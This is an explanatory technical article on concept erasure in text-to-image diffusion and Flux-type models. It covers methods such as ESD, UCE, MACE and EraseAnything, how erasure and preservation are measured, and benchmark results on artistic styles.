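# Does concept erasure in image models handle entities and relations as well as artistic styles?

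## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image model?

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept but still draws everything else. The concept to be erased, called the target, may be a painter's style, a breed of dog, a film star's face or a kind of violent scene. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) say that when a prompt includes the target, the image should fall outside the set of images that typically represent it. For example, a request for a painting in the style of Van Gogh should still produce a painting, but one that does not resemble Van Gogh's work.

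Developers train image models on images and captions from the web, in collections too large to filter thoroughly. The finished models can then reproduce copyrighted styles, recognizable people and explicit content, as *VisualErase* (2026) notes, and this creates the demand for erasure. Several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, because it could imitate living illustrators on request. People whose faces a model can draw have reason to fear deepfakes. Owners of characters may also want them erased, and *GrOCE* (2025), which describes one erasure method, uses Minions, Batman and Snoopy among its test cases. Some images should not be available to anyone, and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux models, trained one of them against producing non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025)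 in *FLUX.1 Kontext*.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reviews older ways to prevent unwanted images, which work poorly once a model is public. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for unsafe images that anyone with the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On 4,703 prompts likely to provoke inappropriate pictures, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the retrained version still produced 417. Editing the finished model takes far less computation than retraining, and the edit remains when someone copies the model's weights.

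### From prompt to picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers take an image, mix random noise into it, and have a neural network predict the noise they added. Training pushes down the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z is the noisy image, t is the step (in effect, how noisy the image is), c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, asks the network for a prediction, takes away part of the predicted noise, and repeats. Depending on the system this takes tens of steps or as many as a thousand.

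Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the model removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the clean result back into pixels. The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid and then expands it again.

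The model's text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and a description that fits it.

Those vectors reach the image through cross-attention, layers in which every region of the image draws on every token of the prompt. The formula is

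Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of the key vectors. The model compares each region's query with each token's key, the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the values. A region where a dog is taking shape tends to put much of its weight on "dog". *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these weights as a map for each word, using a picture made from a prompt with a bear and a bird.

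Cross-attention, however, holds only part of what the model can do with a word. The U-Net also has self-attention, in which regions of the image influence each other without any text. Gandikota and colleagues compared the two while the model drew similar cars from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed to the car's features either way. They call the cross-attention parameters a "gateway to the prompt", and an edit that blocks a concept there may leave much of the model's ability to draw it intact.

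One more ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the model's prediction with the prompt and without it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, get both predictions from one network by blanking out the label or prompt at random during training, so that the network also learns to work without one. At each step of generation the software then uses

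ε(z, t, ∅) + α · [ε(z, t, c) − ε(z, t, ∅)]

where ∅ is the empty prompt and α the guidance scale. With α = 1 this is just the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Larger values push the image harder towards the text, at some cost in variety; 7.5 is a common setting. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the one without, so α is 1 + w.)

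The bracketed difference isolates what the prompt adds. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified it tenfold and decoded it into an image, the image showed the concept's styles and attributes. Several erasure methods in effect train the model to subtract this difference where it would normally add it.

### What changes in Flux-type models

Most early work on erasure used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or its close relatives, but newer models have a different architecture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the central change with Stable Diffusion 3, and Flux extended it.

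A transformer replaces the U-Net and treats patches of the compressed image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model treats text. It joins the text and image tokens into one sequence and runs attention over all of it, a method called joint attention. Attention now updates the text tokens using the image patches as well as the reverse, so the representation of "dog" changes as the picture forms, whereas the U-Net used a fixed set of text vectors. *SHIFT* (2026) describes the two types of block that Flux uses for this. Double-stream blocks keep separate weights for text and image and mix them only in the attention step, while single-stream blocks process both with the same weights.

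The text encoder differs as well. FLUX.1 relies mainly on T5, a Google language model trained only on text, which produces a vector for each token. It uses CLIP only for a single vector that represents the whole prompt. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) derives this description from the source code. FLUX.2 replaces the text encoder with Mistral-3, a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX.2*, 2025). FLUX.1's network also predicts a velocity, the direction along a straight line between noise and image, whereas older models predict the noise itself. This change causes little trouble for erasure, since one can take the difference between two velocities just as well as between two noise predictions.

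The loss of separate cross-attention layers is a bigger problem, because many erasure methods edit exactly those layers. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *EraseAnything++* that such methods do not carry over directly to Flux and leave "concept residue". Some methods also use the text encoder to find words close in meaning to the target, and T5 can do this poorly. When Fan and colleagues searched its vocabulary of over 30,000 entries for the nearest neighbours of "nude", the top three included "lean" and "deer". A result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore weak evidence about Flux until someone repeats it there.

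### One prompt, four kinds of target

Researchers use "concept" for very different things. Given the prompt "a Van Gogh painting of a boy hugging a dog", someone could want to erase a style (the look of the whole picture), an entity (an object, person or character in it), a relation between entities (such as hugging or riding), or a combination of concepts that matters only when its parts appear together.

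| Target concept | What should remain in this picture | What the model should still draw for other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | A painting of a boy hugging a dog, in another manner | Other painters' styles |
| Dog (entity) | A boy in Van Gogh's style, hugging something else or nothing | Cats, wolves, boys |
| Hugging (relation) | A boy and a dog in Van Gogh's style, not embracing | The same pair playing, walking or sitting side by side |
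| Boy + hugging + dog (combination) | A Van Gogh painting that lacks at least one of the three | Boys, dogs, and hugs between other people |

The style is the easiest case to specify. If a method removes the brushwork and colours, the boy, the hug and the dog remain. "Painting" is an obvious choice for the anchor concept, the concept that replaces the target.

Erasing the dog is harder because a hug needs a recipient. If the anchor is "cat", the hug can remain. If the anchor is empty, the model either draws the boy with his arms around nothing or drops the hug as well. *GrOCE* has a similar test case, erasing penguins from "Penguins eat fish", where something else has to eat the fish or the eating disappears too. Erasing a named person is slightly different. If the boy were a real, named child, erasing his likeness should leave some other boy in his place, and the model should still draw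 boys.

Hugging has no obvious neutral replacement. A boy and a dog in one picture must stand in some relation to each other, so erasing one relation means choosing another, even if it is only "next to". The dog occupies its own region of the image, but the hug consists of how the two bodies are placed, and the arms that form it belong to the boy, who is supposed to stay. Hugging also has a direction, since "a boy hugging a dog" and "a dog hugging a boy" use the same words but describe different pictures. *GrOCE* includes an example with an action, "The little boy is running". Erasing running is simpler than erasing hugging because it involves only one participant, who can stand still instead.

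*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) aims to erase combinations of concepts, because harmless parts can together form an inappropriate theme. A child, drinking and wine are each unobjectionable, and a model that couldn't draw any one of them would be badly damaged, but a developer may well want to prevent pictures of a child drinking wine. Quite different sets of words can also produce the same theme, so blocking one phrasing does little to prevent it. The same approach applies to the harmless example of the boy and his dog, where the edit should leave each drawable and prevent only pictures of the two together.

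### Measuring absence and preservation

Studies of erasure need to measure both whether the target is absent and how well the edited model still draws everything else, which is called preservation. Absence or preservation alone is trivial to achieve, since a model that outputs only grey squares never reproduces Van Gogh's style, and an unedited model preserves everything.

Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to do more damage to the model's other concepts. Gandikota and colleagues varied the strength of their edit when erasing nudity. The weakest setting removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. The strongest removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. An erasure figure is therefore of little use without a preservation figure, and comparisons between methods need both.

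The CLIP score is the easiest measure to run. It automatically measures how closely an image matches a text by comparing the vectors that CLIP gives to each. After a successful erasure, images should score low against the target's description and high against ordinary captions. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports both scores for artistic styles and subtracts the target score from the caption score, so a larger difference means a more selective erasure.

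CLIP scores are a rough measure of how well an image matches a caption. When Gandikota and colleagues tested everyday captions, real photographs scored 0.1561, Stable Diffusion's images 0.1592, and images from a model with nudity erased 0.1585. Both sets of generated images scored slightly higher than the real photographs. The score also covers the whole image, so a picture of a boy sitting next to a dog would probably match "a boy hugging a dog" rather well. CLIP scores are therefore fine for judging general quality but poor for judging whether the hug has been erased.

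For objects, a trained classifier gives a clearer measure of erasure. Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how often ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ranked the correct label first. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns and from 15.6% to 0.6% for cassette players. The starting accuracy matters because the unedited model rarely drew a recognizable cassette player. More recent work often uses detectors, which look for a thing anywhere in the image. *HOSE* (2026) uses OWL-v2 to detect objects and NudeNet to detect explicit content. These tools suit entities. ImageNet's labels, for example, name things and don't include relations such as hugging.

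Detecting a style is harder to automate, but people can help. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five genuine works by an artist plus one further image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The average rating was only 3.85 when the further image was genuine, and 3.16 when it was by a similar artist. This narrow gap is a reason for caution about any claim that a style is or isn't present.

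How well an edit seems to preserve other concepts depends heavily on which ones are tested. Many studies use captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, so an edit could ruin the model's ability to imitate every painter close to Van Gogh and still score well. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks stress the strength of erasure and give little attention to concepts that resemble the target. After erasing the dog, a good test is whether the model can still draw a wolf; after erasing the hug, it may be whether the model can still draw a boy carrying the dog.

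### Suppression and removal

A concept that is absent from the test images may have been either suppressed or removed. Suppression means the model doesn't produce the concept when a prompt names it but can still produce it in some other way. Removal means the model can no longer produce it at all.

Kim and Qi's definition does not separate suppression from removal, because it covers only what the model generates when the prompt includes the target. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) concludes that methods may work by either of two principles, "guidance based avoidance" or "destruction based removal". Even within one paper, "erase" can mean both. Gandikota and colleagues write of removing a concept directly from the model's parameters, but the version they recommend for artists edits only the cross-attention layers, and they say it erases Van Gogh's style specifically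 when the prompt mentions his name. One would expect a low score on "a Van Gogh painting" from either suppression or removal.

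## How do the main methods erase a concept?

To erase a concept, a developer has to decide which part of the model to change and what the model should output instead when a prompt names the concept, since the network always outputs some prediction. Kim and Qi sort the methods by technique. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small steps, closed-form editing computes new weights with a single formula, and inference-time methods intervene while the model generates an image, without changing the weights.

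Researchers developed most of the well-known methods in 2023 and 2024 for Stable Diffusion's U-Net. These methods are outdated for current models, but they are still used as baselines, for example in the benchmark *EMMA* (2025), and newer methods for Flux reuse their loss functions. In the formulas below, ε₀ is the original model, ε_θ is the model being edited, c_T is a prompt that contains the target, and c_A is the same prompt with the anchor in place of the target.

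### ESD: steering away from the target

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns classifier-free guidance against the target. It trains the edited model so that its prediction for the target prompt equals

ε₀(z, t, ∅) − η · [ε₀(z, t, c_T) − ε₀(z, t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the prompt's contribution, so the model learns to subtract what guidance would normally add. The edit divides the likelihood of each image by P(c|x)^η, which most reduces the likelihood of images that the original model associates strongly with the target.

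Training needs only the target's name, not a set of images. At each step, the edited model partly generates a picture from the target prompt. The frozen original then makes two predictions for that picture, one with the prompt and one without. The software combines these as above and adjusts the edited model to bring its prediction closer to the result. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps per concept.

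Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the second number stand for Van Gogh's style and the first for everything else. Suppose the unprompted prediction is (1, 0) and the prediction for "a Van Gogh painting" is (1, 2). The prompt contributes (0, 2), so with η = 1 the training target is

(1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2)

Guidance then amplifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model produced (1, 0) + 7.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 15). If training succeeds perfectly, the edited model produces (1, 0) + 7.5 × (0, −2) = (1, −15), a strong push away from Van Gogh. The formula doesn't specify what to draw instead. As a result, when Fuchi and Takagi (2024) erased the Eiffel Tower with ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, the tower disappeared, but the new pictures had nothing to do with the prompt.

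This calculation assumes that the unprompted prediction is still (1, 0) after the edit. ESD's loss trains only the prediction for the target prompt, but both predictions come from the same weights, so the unprompted one can drift. If it drifts to (1, −1), guidance gives (1, −1) + 7.5 × (0, −1) = (1, −8.5), a weaker push. If it drifts to (1, −2), guidance has no difference to amplify. The loss also leaves out other prompts, so a description of swirling brushwork that produced (1, 2) before the edit may still do so afterwards, depending on how far the change generalizes.

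The effect of ESD depends partly on which weights the training may alter. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes everything else in the U-Net. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other painters' work also lost aspects of his style. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for objects and nudity.

### Concept Ablation: matching an anchor

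Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, begin with the question that ESD leaves open, namely what the model should draw instead. The user supplies an anchor that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet. The aim is for the edited model's images of the target to follow the same distribution as the original model's images of the anchor. Kumari and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and show that for a diffusion model it comes down to minimizing

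‖ε_θ(z, t, c_T) − ε₀(z, t, c_A)‖

To erase Grumpy Cat, "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 images from them. The method adds noise to these images and trains the model until its prediction for "photo of a Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "photo of a cat", the anchor. The anchor prediction comes from the model being trained and is held fixed at each step, which saves the memory that a second copy of the network would use. An additional loss preserves the model's predictions for "cat", which matters because the name "Grumpy Cat" contains that word. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

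In the example above, suppose "a painting" gives (1, 0.5), since an average painting looks slightly like a Van Gogh. Concept Ablation trains the Van Gogh prompt to give (1, 0.5) too, and guidance turns that into (1, 3.75), whereas ESD ended at (1, −15). Using an anchor therefore leads to an ordinary painting, while ESD's subtraction leads to an image even less like a Van Gogh than an ordinary painting is.

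Kumari and colleagues also tried changing only the target's vector in the text encoder. This erased the concept when prompts used its exact name, but often failed when the name was slightly misspelled. Editing the cross-attention layers was more robust to misspellings but degraded related concepts slightly more.

### UCE: solving for the weights

In cross-attention, the model obtains keys and values by multiplying each text vector by a matrix, so k = W_k c and v = W_v c. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, use this to avoid training altogether. If a new matrix W turns the target's vector into what the old matrix W₀ made of the anchor's, the rest of the network receives the anchor. Their method, UCE, minimizes

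Σ_E ‖W c_i − W₀ c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the targets E, each with its anchor c_i*, and the second over a list P of concepts to preserve. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = (Σ_E W₀ c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together span the whole space of text vectors. UCE guarantees this by adding preservation terms along every coordinate axis. With weight λ, these terms add up to a penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² on any change to the matrix. The computation takes less than a minute. The anchor can be "art" for an artist and is the empty prompt for nudity. When a name has several tokens, UCE aligns the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor.

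The choice of anchor still matters. When Fuchi and Takagi used UCE to erase Monet's style with "impressionism" as the anchor, the pictures changed little, because impressionism includes Monet.

With one target, no preservation list and a target vector of length 1, the solution is short enough to work through:

W = W₀ + (W₀c_A − W₀c_T) c_Tᵀ / (1 + λ)

The bracket is the gap between the original outputs for target and anchor. For any other text vector x, the edit moves the output by (c_T · x) / (1 + λ) times that gap. For unit-length vectors, c_T · x is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With λ = 0.1:

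| Text vector | Cosine with target | Movement, as a share of the target's gap |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 1.0 | 1 / 1.1 = 91% |
| A close neighbour | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.1 = 55% |
| A description in quite different words | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.1 = 9% |

The edit closes 91% of the gap for the target and moves the neighbour by 55% of that gap. A smaller penalty moves both further, and the two figures approach 100% and 60% as λ approaches zero.

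Adding the neighbour to the preservation list, P, does help. Solving the same problem again with the neighbour in P moves the target 87% of the gap and the neighbour only 7%. This is a good trade-off, but it is available only for concepts that someone thought to list.

The arithmetic therefore implies that erasing a concept will damage its neighbours and, for the same reason, only weakly erase distant descriptions of it. Published findings fit both predictions. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists with UCE, they had to list at least 500 others for preservation before unlisted artists were almost unaffected. When they erased single objects without a preservation list, average accuracy on the other objects rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, but those objects included French horns, churches and a species of fish, which are not close neighbours. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention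 Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that paraphrases which evoke a target without naming it consistently get past closed-form edits.

The percentages apply to the output of one matrix, and many more layers turn that output into a picture, so a neighbouring concept whose keys and values change by 55% will not necessarily look 55% different.

### MACE: the words around the target

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *MACE* that edits dealing only with the target's own tokens can fail to remove the concept fully. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in a prompt about a puppy the other tokens also carry some information about puppies. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-text marker, the model still drew a puppy.

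MACE therefore begins with the words around the target. To erase "airplane", it uses a least-squares formula like UCE's to give each surrounding word the keys and values it would have had if the prompt had contained "sky" instead of "airplane". At this stage it does not change the target's own keys and values.

It then deals with the target's tokens by training a LoRA, a small addition to a weight matrix made from the product of two thin matrices, so that there are few numbers to learn. The original model generates eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation tool marks where the target appears in each. Training minimizes

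Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map of a target token, M is the mask that marks the target's region, and ⊙ multiplies them point by point. The token loses its influence on the region where it used to form the object.

Lu and colleagues concentrate this training on the less noisy steps, mostly between 200 and 400 on a scale of 1,000. The noisiest steps come first and determine little more than that the image will contain a face. The person's identity appears later. If the edit leaves the noisiest steps alone, a developer can erase Paul Walker with less damage to images of other people called Paul.

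MACE trains a separate LoRA for each target. Averaging many LoRAs weakens them all, so MACE solves another least-squares problem to find one set of matrices that reproduces the effect of each. This lets it erase up to 100 concepts. Because MACE is specific to diffusion models, *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) leaves it out of tests on autoregressive models, which produce an image piece by piece. The paper keeps UCE as a baseline because UCE's formula also applies to these models.

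### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Instead of choosing a replacement, one can simply train the model to get worse at the target. Ordinary training lowers the error in predicting the noise, and gradient ascent raises it:

minimize −‖ε − ε₀(z, t, c_φ(y_T))‖²

Here y_T is a caption that names the target and c_φ is the text encoder, the only part that Fuchi and Takagi allow to change. They use four real images of the target and stop after four or five passes, since the error has no upper limit and longer training would wreck the encoder. Erasing Van Gogh's style takes seven or eight seconds, compared with ten minutes for UCE and an hour for ESD in their comparison. (*Beyond Text Prompts*, which also trains on images of the target, gives two minutes for UCE and 44 for ESD, according to its supplement.)

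Although nobody specifies an anchor, a related concept tends to replace the target. "Snoopy" becomes a dog, and the Eiffel Tower becomes some other tower. This is probably because a small change to the encoder moves the target's vector only a short way, into the region of similar concepts. The loss does not ensure this outcome. When Kumari and colleagues tried a version of gradient ascent on the image network, it damaged concepts close to the target.

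Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, do the opposite first. They fine-tune the model to draw the target more, record how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original:

τ = θ_tuned − θ₀, then θ_edited = θ₀ − ατ

The difference τ is the task vector, and α sets the strength of the edit. During fine-tuning, every image of the target has an empty caption, so the weight change does not depend on any name. ESD-x and UCE instead erase whatever has a text vector close to the name's.

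Pham and colleagues tested the contrast on a toy model that draws handwritten digits. Its prompt is only eight numbers, so they could search a whole grid of possible prompts. After they fine-tuned one copy to draw other digits when given the prompt for zero, some prompts on a fairly coarse grid still produced zeros with high probability. Subtracting a task vector instead lowered that probability across all the grids they searched.

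Large models have far too many possible prompts for such a search. To choose α for Stable Diffusion, Pham and colleagues find 100 varied input vectors from which the original model draws the target, then raise α until the edited model no longer draws the target from them. However, a strong edit can damage unrelated concepts. Leaving some layers unedited reduces the damage, but the best layers to leave depend on the target.

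### STEREO: searching before erasing

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) alternates between erasing the target and looking for an input vector that brings it back. It looks for this vector with textual inversion, which searches for a vector that makes the model reproduce a few example images. Each round adds to a collection of such vectors.

They then discard the edited model, which all those rounds have damaged, and erase once from the original using the whole collection. The training target combines several prompts:

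ε₀(∅) + η_A [ε₀(c_A) − ε₀(∅)] − Σ η_j [ε₀(p_j) − ε₀(∅)]

with z and t omitted for brevity. The anchor c_A attracts, while the target's name and the vectors from the search, p_j, repel. It is in effect ESD with an anchor and a much longer list of things to avoid.

Srivatsan and colleagues say that STEREO largely preserves the model's usefulness, but later comparisons are less favourable. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) finds it among the most robust methods but also finds that it significantly degrades preservation, and *SuMa* (2025) notes a loss of image quality. This is roughly what one would expect from UCE's arithmetic, since each extra vector to avoid has neighbours of its own.

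### What people now use on Flux

Flux has no separate cross-attention layers for UCE or MACE to edit. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) presented *EraseAnything* as the first method designed for flow-based models of this type. *EraseAnything++* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to video and changes how it balances erasure against preservation. Both methods train LoRAs.

The erasure part begins with ESD's formula, with velocities v in place of noise predictions:

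‖v_θ(z, t, c_T) − {v₀(z, t, ∅) − η [v₀(z, t, c_T) − v₀(z, t, ∅)]}‖²

Fan and colleagues found that this alone left traces of the target, so they also penalize attention to it. Even in joint attention, the target's tokens have their own columns in the attention matrix, and the penalty is the sum of the weights in those columns. Setting the columns to zero also removes a concept, but a misspelled or altered word bypasses this. Fan and colleagues shuffle the order of the words in the prompt so that the training doesn't depend on a fixed position.

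For preservation, they train the model to keep its old velocities on prompts that should not change. They say this is not enough for abstract styles and "complex relationships" that the training prompts don't mention. So they add a contrastive loss, which compares the attention features of the target word, F_T, with those of a synonym, F_syn, and of three unrelated concepts, F_1 to F_3, suggested by GPT-4o. It uses the ratio

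Σ exp(F_T · F_i / τ) / exp(F_T · F_syn / τ)

Here τ is a temperature, set at 0.07, that controls how sharply the loss separates similar features from dissimilar ones. The stated aim is to draw the target towards the unrelated concepts and away from its synonym, which means making the ratio larger. Fan and colleagues print the logarithm of this ratio as a loss to minimize, which as written would have the opposite effect, so the sign is presumably a slip. It seems odd to count this as preservation, since it directly breaks the link between a word and its meaning.

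EraseAnything++ adds the erasure loss L_e to a weighted preservation loss λL_p and adjusts the weight λ during training. The weight rises if the last step harmed preservation by more than a set tolerance, and falls otherwise. This approximates gradient surgery, a procedure that needs more computation. Gradient surgery computes an update direction separately for each loss and corrects the erasure update where it would harm preservation too much.

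Other methods from 2026 for these models work on the velocity directly. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), this method defines the concept's direction as the difference between the velocities for target and anchor, and corrects the velocity for the user's prompt only where that velocity points towards the target. Without this condition, the correction also damages unrelated pictures. *FlowErase-OPD* itself erases several concepts from a single model by distillation, a form of training in which one model learns from another's predictions. *Mosaic* (2026) also aims to erase several concepts at once, by blending velocity fields.

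### Subtracting from the prompt

A developer can also intervene before the image network receives the prompt. Let e be a vector from the prompt and d a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the target. The simplest version replaces e with

e − β (e · d) d

With β = 1, this removes everything in e that lies along d. The geometry is the same as in UCE, so a neighbour at cosine 0.6 loses a component of length 0.6, and a distant description hardly changes. Unlike in UCE, the software can check each prompt first and subtract only when the target seems to be present. Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery is a recent method of this type.

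These methods leave the weights unchanged, so they are quick to apply and easy to reverse. That suits a company that runs the model on its own servers, but the methods offer little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then run the model without the subtraction.

### A concept as the meaning of a phrase

Most of these methods treat a concept as whatever a word or short phrase refers to. ESD starts from a name, Concept Ablation swaps one name for another inside a prompt, and EraseAnything++ penalizes specified tokens. *SPEED* (2025), a closed-form method that maps Snoopy to "dog", makes this assumption explicit. It combines the tokens that express a concept into a single vector and moves that vector to the anchor's. Task vectors are the main exception because they define the target through images with empty captions. Image-supervised erasure also relies partly on images.

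The assumption is reasonable for an artist's style. "Van Gogh" means much the same in a prompt about a harbour as in one about a bedroom, few prompts use his name for anything but his style, and "painting" can replace it in almost any prompt.

What "hugging" contributes to a picture depends on who is hugging whom. An edit to the vector for "hugging" would probably affect "a boy hugging a dog" and "a dog hugging a boy" about equally, so a developer who wanted to erase only one of them could not specify which with a single vector for the word. EraseAnything++ shuffles the words in the prompt, which is harmless when the target is a brand or nudity, but these two prompts differ only in word order.

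MACE has a further difficulty with relations. Its mask should mark where the target is, but the region of a hug consists of the boy and the dog, who should both remain. Its finding about neighbouring words suggests that the vectors for "boy" and "dog" also carry some information about the hug, so removing that information risks changing the boy and the dog too.

*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tunes the balance between erasure and preservation by trial for each type of concept. The types it names are nudity, style and object, which do not include relations. The CoGFD method of Nie and colleagues goes beyond single concepts, but it targets combinations of concepts rather than relations.

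It may still be possible to erase a relation. Someone who wants to remove all hugs doesn't need to distinguish the two prompts, and mapping "hugging" to "standing next to" might remove many of them. Prompts that describe a hug without using the word, such as "a boy with his arms around a dog", would be harder to handle. If their vectors are far from that of "hugging", then by UCE's arithmetic the edit should barely affect them.

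## How well are artistic styles erased?

Artists' styles were among the first targets that researchers tried to erase, and the early results looked very good. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five contemporary styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. Four were those of the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the fifth was that of the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. In their user study, people also rated the model's imitations on the same scale of 1 to 5 as genuine work:

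| Picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Genuine work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Imitation by the unedited model | 3.21 |
| Genuine work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased a different artist | 2.92 |
| Imitation after ESD-x erased this artist | 1.12 |

The unedited model's imitations were rated about as convincing as genuine work by a similar artist, and erasure lowered the rating almost to the bottom of the scale. Two methods that steer generation without changing the weights lowered it less. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the rating to 2.00, and a negative prompt, which names what the image should not contain, reduced it to 2.22.

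The edited model's images were rated 1.12, far below the 3.16 for similar artists, so the model did not simply switch to a comparable painter. One would expect this from ESD, which has no anchor. However, people might also give a 1 to an artist picked at random, and the study has no such rating for comparison. Erasing one artist lowered the ratings for imitations of the others only from 3.21 to 2.92, and the error margins overlap.

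Erasure looks less selective when measured with LPIPS, which compares two images using the features of a neural network. A higher value means a more visible difference. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to the five styles above and to five famous painters. Images in the erased artist's style changed by 0.38 on average, and images in other artists' styles changed by 0.21, more than half as much. However, LPIPS measures any visible change, so a new composition in the same style also raises it.

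Gandikota and colleagues also erased a single painting, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, by training on noisy versions of the real painting instead of pictures the model had generated. The edited model no longer reproduced the painting, but in the sample pictures Van Gogh's style and other memorized artworks hardly changed. Erasing several artworks at once did alter other memorized artworks, though pictures that weren't art stayed much the same. A memorized painting therefore behaves more like an entity than a style, and erasing only an artist's best-known work would do little to stop the model from imitating them.

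### UnlearnCanvas: 60 styles and 20 kinds of object

Studies with human raters are slow, and classifiers often misidentify real artistic styles in generated images. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, report that a classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, recognized the style of 85.4% of genuine test images. It recognized the style of only 56.7% of images generated by a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained on the same collection. If a classifier misses the style of over 40% of generated images before any erasure, a miss afterwards is weak evidence that the style has been erased.

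They therefore built a benchmark from styles that are easy to tell apart. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and waterfalls, and used the photo-editing service Fotor to render each photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 images. The styles include Cubism and Impressionism, but also Bricks, Joy and Magic Cube. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images, with captions of the form "An image of dogs in Crayon style", and trained a classifier that recognized the style in 98% of the model's pictures. *I-CARE* (2026) points out that because accuracy is nearly perfect before an edit, the scores afterward effectively measure what the edit changed.

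Each test erases one style or one kind of object, then measures how often the classifier no longer finds the target, how often it still recognizes other concepts of the same type (style or object), and how often it recognizes concepts of the other type. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists results for twelve methods, and the table shows nine of them. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

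| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
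| SPM | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
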